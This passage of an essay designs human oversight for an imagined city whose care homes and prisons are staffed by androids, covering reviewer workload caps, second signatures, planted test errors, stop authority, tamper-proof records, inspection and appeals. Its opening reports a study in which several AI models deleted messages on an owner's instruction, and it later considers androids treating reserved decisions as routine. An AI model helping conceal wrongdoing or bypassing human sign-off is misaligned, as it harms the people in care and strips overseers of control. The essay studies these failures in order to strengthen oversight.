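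The same uniformity could protect people if the owner chose one of the quarter of models that never complied. Ten human employees, each with a 66% chance of complying, would almost never all refuse. But an owner who wants fewer delays may prefer a model that rarely objects, even if he plans no crime.

The real difference is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Rivasseau gave each model the same prompt every time, while androids in different buildings would see different things and might respond differently. People don't decide independently either, as Milgram's volunteers showed when they followed the two who refused.

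Buying androids from several manufacturers would help only if their models failed in different situations. The seven models that always deleted the messages each came from a different developer. Models from the same developer can also differ. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 deleted the messages every time, while its later GPT-5.2 never did. That change was an improvement, but an update in the other direction could make all 9,500 of the city's androids more compliant overnight. A director who wanted a more compliant human staff would have to replace people one by one, and anyone he dismissed could talk to a reporter.

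## Arrangements that keep humans in charge

Because an owner can update 9,500 androids overnight, the imagined city needs checks that work even if none of its staff object. Many such checks have been proposed, but researchers know relatively little about them. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks in controlled studies. Cancer laboratories, airports, psychiatric hospitals and prisons offer better evidence because they have had to check dangerous decisions for decades.

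*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes many of the controls that a machine-staffed institution would need. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared the report for the Australian government in August 2026 as guidance for organisations that run several AI agents. The report assumes that the people in charge follow the agreed rules, so it helps more when reviewers are overworked than when a prison director is concealing misconduct.

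### Named humans and second signatures

A reserved decision needs a named human, and Reid and colleagues propose also linking every AI agent to a named person who answers for its behaviour. However, an owner could name the same person for every decision and agent. American rules for medical laboratories limit this. Each laboratory has a director who remains responsible for any duty he delegates, according to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. He may direct at most five laboratories and must visit each one at least every six months. A similar rule would stop the city's owner from naming one manager for all 111 care homes.

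The most serious decisions should need a second signature. In England and Wales, detaining someone in a psychiatric hospital normally requires recommendations from two doctors and an application by a third person, usually a specially trained social worker. In an emergency one doctor is enough, but the detention lapses after 72 hours unless a second doctor agrees. The city could treat solitary confinement the same way, with a much shorter time limit on orders made by one officer alone.

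A second signature adds no protection if the second person just trusts the first. British law requires two doctors to certify most abortions, and in 2012 England's care regulator found that at 14 locations one of the two doctors had signed forms in advance. Suppose two prison officers each miss 40% of wrong requests. Together they miss only 16% if they judge independently, but still 40% if the second always follows the first, even though the prison has paid for twice the staff time. Each officer should therefore write down a view before seeing the other's.

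### Limits on reviewers' workload

Cervical cancer screening has had a legal cap on workload for decades. Technicians search slides for abnormal cells. Most slides are normal, but missing an abnormal one can be fatal, so the job is much like reviewing an android's requests. An American technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and the rule quoted by Roberson (2012) forbids laboratories to use this maximum as a performance target. *Informatics applied to cytology* puts the hourly limit at 12.5 slides, which allows just under five minutes per slide.

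Each technician also has a personal limit. Under the rule, reproduced by omb.report, a supervisor bases this limit partly on a recheck of 10% of the cases the technician passed as negative, and reassesses it at least every six months. A care home could do the same for its reviewers, since a nurse with 20 years' experience may safely handle more requests than a new one.

Working faster measurably increases errors. Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, cite research in which technicians cut their time per slide from 5 minutes to 3.7, which would raise the number of slides read in an eight-hour day from 96 to 130. False negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, even though an automated system was helping them.

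Regulators have nevertheless doubled the cap to 200 slides for technicians who use one such system. New York State's proposed standards set a stricter limit of 80, according to Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026). Roberson complains in a submission that the 100-slide rule predates automated screening, and owners of androids will make the same complaint about any cap on reviewers. A better machine may justify a higher cap, but the owner should have to prove it by counting missed errors, because saving time does not show that the machine is safe.

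Organisations also need a rule for what to do when reviewers reach their cap. Reid and colleagues want organisations to set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and each level of risk. When requests exceed it, they want organisations to slow their agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers. A prison could postpone routine cell searches, because an officer has to judge what they turn up. A care home has few tasks it can postpone to reduce reviewers' workload, so it needs more spare reviewers.

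*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) warns that review capacity grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers hired, while the work can compound. It makes an exception for hospitals that control their own caseload. A care home is in a similar position because its number of residents is fixed. A benefit office is more exposed because claimants can use their own AI agents to submit applications and appeals.

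An owner can also stay under the cap by having the androids refer fewer decisions, which can be sensible. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request, and finds that referring everything can be less safe than referring less. No human reviewers took part, but the result fits the evidence on approval fatigue. However, the owner might drop whichever referrals cost the most, so an inspector should have to approve the list of referrals.

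### What happens while a decision waits

Under *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, a request counts as refused if no reviewer can answer while the action could still be reversed. It also ties the rules for referral to staffing, because nobody can sensibly choose which requests to refer without knowing how many reviewers are available.

Refusal is a good default when an android wants to sedate someone or extend a prisoner's isolation, but not when a resident has asked for a painkiller or a doctor, since refusing would leave the resident suffering and save the owner money. The default should therefore be whatever restricts the person least or helps them soonest. Where that is unclear, the city could choose the option that costs the owner more, which would give him a reason to hire reviewers.

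Some defaults will go wrong, so officers need a way to mark urgent threats for immediate review. Inspectors should also count how often defaults take effect, because if a third of isolation cases end when time runs out, the prison is no longer deciding those cases.

### Planted errors

Planting errors gives reviewers feedback they otherwise lack and shows their employer whether they are paying attention. Airports do this with fake threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe software that adds a stored X-ray of a gun or bomb to the image of a real bag. Screeners then learn whether they spotted it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these images to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

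Planting threats also makes them less rare, which matters because people are worse at finding rare things. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people detected fewer targets when about 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. Suppose one in 1,000 of the androids' requests is wrong and the city plants an error in one of every 50. Wrong requests become about 20 times as common but still make up only about 2% of the total. Planting an error in one of every ten requests would probably keep reviewers more alert, but it would take up a tenth of their time.

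Test results are reliable only if the planted threat images look realistic. Screeners at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied caught 88% of the planted threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Some screeners may therefore be learning to recognize fake images.

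Results from undercover tests, in which someone carries a forbidden item through the checkpoint, can look much worse. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* repeats an anonymous source's claim that American checkpoints failed about 80% of the time. The report behind that claim is classified, and undercover tests cover equipment and procedures as well as screeners, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

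Agencies that test their own staff may overstate how well those staff perform. GAO's *Aviation Security*, an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, reports that in 2015 the airport security agency found its own covert test results unreliable. Its officers had probably performed worse than their scores indicated, and the agency hired a contractor to run independent checks. Airports had also submitted incomplete data on planted images for every year from 2009 to 2014.

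For AI agents, Reid and colleagues suggest planting requests that are known to be wrong and replaying near misses. If a reviewer approves a planted request, someone must make sure it is never carried out on a resident. A good planted request would contain an error that the reviewer could find by going to look, so that the test rewards nurses who check in person. One example is a request to sedate a man for shouting when he is asleep in his chair.

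Managers should be slow to punish anyone over the results. A reviewer who handles 28 requests a shift, one in 50 of them planted, needs about seven weeks to see 20 planted ones. If she catches 16 of those, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

### Authority to stop the machines

If the night supervisor in the restraint case had switched off her androids, hundreds of residents would have been left without help. Reid and colleagues argue that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, undo actions it has prepared or force the system into manual mode. A stop order must also reach any agents that the stopped one has set to work, or they may keep running. Often it is enough to suspend some actions, such as physical holds, while the androids go on serving meals.

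An institution can switch to manual operation only if it has enough people to do the work. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware attack disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, and hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Staff went back to pen and paper, and care continued because the doctors and nurses were still there. The city's homes, by contrast, have on average fewer than one person each on duty.

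The number of people needed depends on which care counts as essential. If one person can provide 15 residents with water, medicine and help to reach the toilet, the care homes would need 667 people on duty if every android stopped. Two people in each home make 222, so another 445 would have to arrive quickly. The city could pay former care workers a retainer, as many fire services do with on-call firefighters. If half of those called could come, the city would need about 890 people on retainer.

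Prisons can lock everyone in for a day, but somebody still has to deliver meals and answer cell alarms. With one officer for every 20 prisoners, the prisons would need 100 officers on duty and 500 on the payroll, as many people as the whole city employs now.

These people must also remember how to do the work. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping a share of decisions for humans, partly to preserve their skills. Drills in which the city stops the androids in one home for one shift would also help. With one drill a day, the city could cover all 111 homes in less than four months. Each drill needs six people for 90 residents, four more than the home would have on duty. A travelling team of about seven employees could supply the extra four.

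Supervisors may still hesitate to stop the androids. A supervisor who is reprimanded for stopping 150 of them over a false alarm will wait longer next time, and so will colleagues who hear about it. The rule should protect supervisors who stop androids by mistake if a reasonable person might have done the same.

### Records and unannounced inspection

Reviewers deal with individual decisions as they arise. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight usually needs at least two more layers: people who watch the system's results over time and can have it redesigned, and people who enforce laws and contracts. Both groups need records that the owner can't edit, so a copy of each record should go immediately to a body the owner doesn't control.

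Much of this information could be public. Reid and colleagues list useful measures of reviewers' work, including how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they override the agents and how many planted errors they catch. These measures can be published without identifying residents, but footage identifies the people in it, so only inspectors, courts and those people or their representatives should have access to it.

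For years the US government relied on staffing figures that nursing homes reported themselves. After it switched to daily payroll records, Kaiser Health News found in 2018 that about seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method. Researchers then used the payroll records to check whether inspections worked.

Inspections of these homes must be unannounced, and anyone who warns a home can be fined. But inspections happen roughly once a year, so managers can guess when the next one is due. Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski reported in 2019 that staffing rose around the annual inspection and fell afterwards. Inspectors should therefore vary the interval widely and visit on some nights and weekends. In a machine-staffed home, they should also compare what they see with the previous month's records, because a home can easily arrange one good day.

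Prison inspectors have stronger rights of access in many countries. The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, a 2002 United Nations treaty, requires member states to let independent visitors into places of detention, show them records and let them speak to detainees in private. In a prison staffed by androids, speaking in private would mean speaking with no android in the room. New Zealand's ombudsman also uses the treaty's powers to visit locked dementia units.

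Giving inspectors access doesn't guarantee change. The chief inspector of prisons for England and Wales can send the justice minister an urgent notification about a dangerous prison, and the minister has to reply publicly within 28 days, but the inspector can't order the minister to do anything. The city's inspectors should at least be able to suspend a particular use of the androids until the owner has fixed the problem.

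Inspection takes much less staff time than care. Four visits a year to each home, with two inspectors spending two days on each visit, would take 1,776 working days, or about eight full-time inspectors.

### Appeal and protected reporting

An appeal should go to a human who took no part in the original decision and doesn't work for the person who made it. The UK Supreme Court ruled on independent review in *Bourgass* (2015), a case about prisoners who had spent months in segregation. The rules required approval from outside the prison after 72 hours, but managers inside it had been approving the extensions. The court held this unlawful because the rule existed to protect prisoners from the prison's own management. The government then changed the rule so that governors can now authorise up to 14 days at a time and need outside approval only after 42 days.

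The case shows how easily a government can weaken an appeal that causes it trouble. Appeals also don't help people who don't know how to make one, as the low appeal rates for health insurance denials suggest. The city should therefore review every isolation automatically after a fixed time. If 100 prisoners a month reached that point and each hearing took two hours, two independent adjudicators could do the work. They should hear the prisoner in person and publish their reasons without his name. When they find a fault that affects other prisoners' cases, the prison should have to reopen those too.

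Protecting workers who report wrongdoing can bring to light problems that nobody appeals. Since 2019, EU law has banned retaliation against workers who report many kinds of lawbreaking. An employer that dismisses a worker after she makes a report has to prove that it did so for another reason. Companies with at least 50 workers must also set up a reporting channel. A company that ran ten of the city's homes would employ only about 38 people in them, so it could fall below that threshold while caring for 900 residents. The threshold should depend on the number of people in care.

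Small human staffs also make anonymity nearly impossible. If only four people work in a home, the manager can easily guess who complained. Engineers, repair workers, visiting doctors and relatives therefore need the same protection.

Even a protected report needs someone to act on it. At Winterbourne View, a private hospital near Bristol for people with learning disabilities, senior nurse Terry Bryan told managers and the regulator about abuse, with no result. He then went to the BBC, and one of its reporters took a job at the hospital and secretly filmed the abuse. Eleven staff were convicted after the 2011 broadcast. An undercover reporter would find few jobs to take in a home run by androids, so the home's inspectors need the power and the duty to follow up every serious report.

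### Independent inspectors and permission that expires

The company that builds the androids, the owner who runs them and the body that inspects them should be separate, because each has a reason to overlook different faults. The builder wants to sell, the owner wants to avoid disruption, and an inspector who helped design the system would be judging their own work. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and a congressional inquiry criticised the arrangement after two crashes killed 346 people.

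The builder knows its androids best, so an inspector who is separate from the builder and can't use that knowledge may miss faults that its engineers would see at once. The inspector can make the builder hand over test results but should also run some tests independently. A levy on all owners could pay for the inspections, as long as no owner can choose their inspector or withhold the fee.

Permission to use androids for care or custody should also expire unless elected representatives renew it. Supporters would then have to make their case again, and opponents would have several years of records to examine. But renewal often becomes a formality. British MPs had to vote every six months on whether to keep the emergency powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020. In September 2020 they voted to keep them by 330 to 24 after a 90-minute debate.

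The city's councillors would be under even more pressure, because a vote against renewal would leave 10,000 residents without care if the homes couldn't run without androids. So the reserve of trained people matters for the vote as well as during a blackout. A vote against renewal could also start a gradual reduction in the number of androids, which would leave time to hire replacements. Residents and prisoners should have a hearing before the vote, because some of them can't vote themselves.

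### The case for rules fixed in advance

Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, thinks much of the effort to keep humans in charge comes too late. He argues that human intervention in a crisis is often too slow and inconsistent, and depends on the same biases the system was meant to correct. In his example, a system sends too many police to minority neighbourhoods. Officers who override it case by case leave the faulty model in place and may cause new problems elsewhere. He wants people to settle the trade-offs before deployment, with democratic accountability, and build those choices into the system.

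The restraint case supports him, because a fixed limit on how long an android may press a frail man against a wall could have saved the resident's life. Fixed limits also take no reviewer's time and apply equally at any hour. Ben Green, who doubts that people can catch a system's errors, reaches a partly similar conclusion. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) quotes his call for a shift "from human oversight to institutional oversight".

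The main objection, raised by Mitchell and colleagues, is that developers build AI agents to be flexible, so no one can list all their possible actions and failures beforehand. They add that thorough testing is too expensive for most organisations. Current practice reflects this caution. In a study of 86 deployed systems cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

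Santoro replies that if a human relies on a cue that is systematic enough to guide decisions, designers can build it into the model. This works for cues that recur, such as a resident struggling to breathe, but less well for rare explanations, such as that a prisoner's "weapon" is part of a broken radio, which may come up once in ten years. A capable model might understand the explanation anyway, but the prison would then be relying on the model's judgement rather than on a rule.

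Rules can also be wrong for everyone at once. Robodebt's income averaging and the Dutch all-or-nothing repayments were both fixed in advance. Santoro could reply that neither rule received honest scrutiny before it took effect, which is true of Robodebt at least. But an institution can't count on honest scrutiny, so it needs people who can stop a bad rule after it starts doing harm.

Using the two methods for different purposes would resolve much of the dispute. Rules should set limits that apply to everyone, such as a maximum length for a hold or a ban on certain drugs. Within those limits, a human should decide whether coercion is justified. Santoro himself wants managers to keep monitoring the results. His approach would leave the city's reviewers with fewer but harder cases.

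### The imagined city, redesigned

If fixed rules and better sorting cut the androids' referrals from 950 an hour to 250, the city's 50 reviewers could spend 12 minutes on each, but with no slack for breaks or busy periods. The other arrangements also add work.

| Work | Reviews per hour |
|---|---|
| Decisions that the androids refer | 250 |
| Second signatures on a tenth of them | 25 |
| Planted errors, about one in 50 | 5 |
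| Later checks on 1% of the decisions no longer referred | 7 |
| Total | 287 |

At 12 minutes each, these reviews would keep 57 people constantly busy. For reviewers to be busy only 80% of the time, the city would need 72 at their desks. After allowing for breaks, it needs 86 on duty and 430 on the payroll, compared with 250 reviewers today. If they worked in teams of about ten with a shared queue, the average wait would be around two and a half minutes.

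Without more staff, the city would have to cut referrals much further. Only about 42 of its 50 reviewers are at their desks at any one time, and at 80% utilization they can complete 168 reviews an hour. The extra work in the table leaves them time for about 143 referred decisions an hour, 15% of the original 950.

Even with 430 reviewers, 700 decisions an hour, or 16,800 a day, would no longer reach a human. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the androids would make about 17 mistakes a day that nobody reviews beforehand, and the later checks would find one of them about every six days. These checks can show whether the error rate is rising, but they protect hardly anyone from a particular mistake.

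How much this matters depends on the decisions, since 17 missed baths would be a minor complaint but wrongly sedating 17 people would be a scandal. The reserved decisions should fit comfortably within the limit of 6,000 reviews a day. If each resident has one medication change a month, clinicians approve about 333 a day. The androids also carry out about 200 physical holds a day, which someone should examine afterwards. Together these take up less than a tenth of the daily reviews, although medication changes come mostly in the daytime and need qualified clinicians.

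The greater risk is that an android treats a reserved decision as routine. If this happened in 1% of those 533 cases, about five a day would go unreviewed. Random checks would rarely find them, but comparing records could. A pharmacist can compare the doses that residents received with the changes that clinicians signed, and an officer can compare the locked cells with the isolation orders. Any mismatch means that a machine has made a decision reserved for a human.

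The redesigned city would employ 430 reviewers, 500 prison officers and 1,110 care staff, enough to keep two people on duty in every home after allowing for holidays and sickness. The total would be 2,040 employees instead of 500, plus the 890 people on call. At €50,000 each, the additional employees would cost about €77 million a year, or roughly €6,400 for each person in care or custody. The retainers, drills and inspectors would cost extra.
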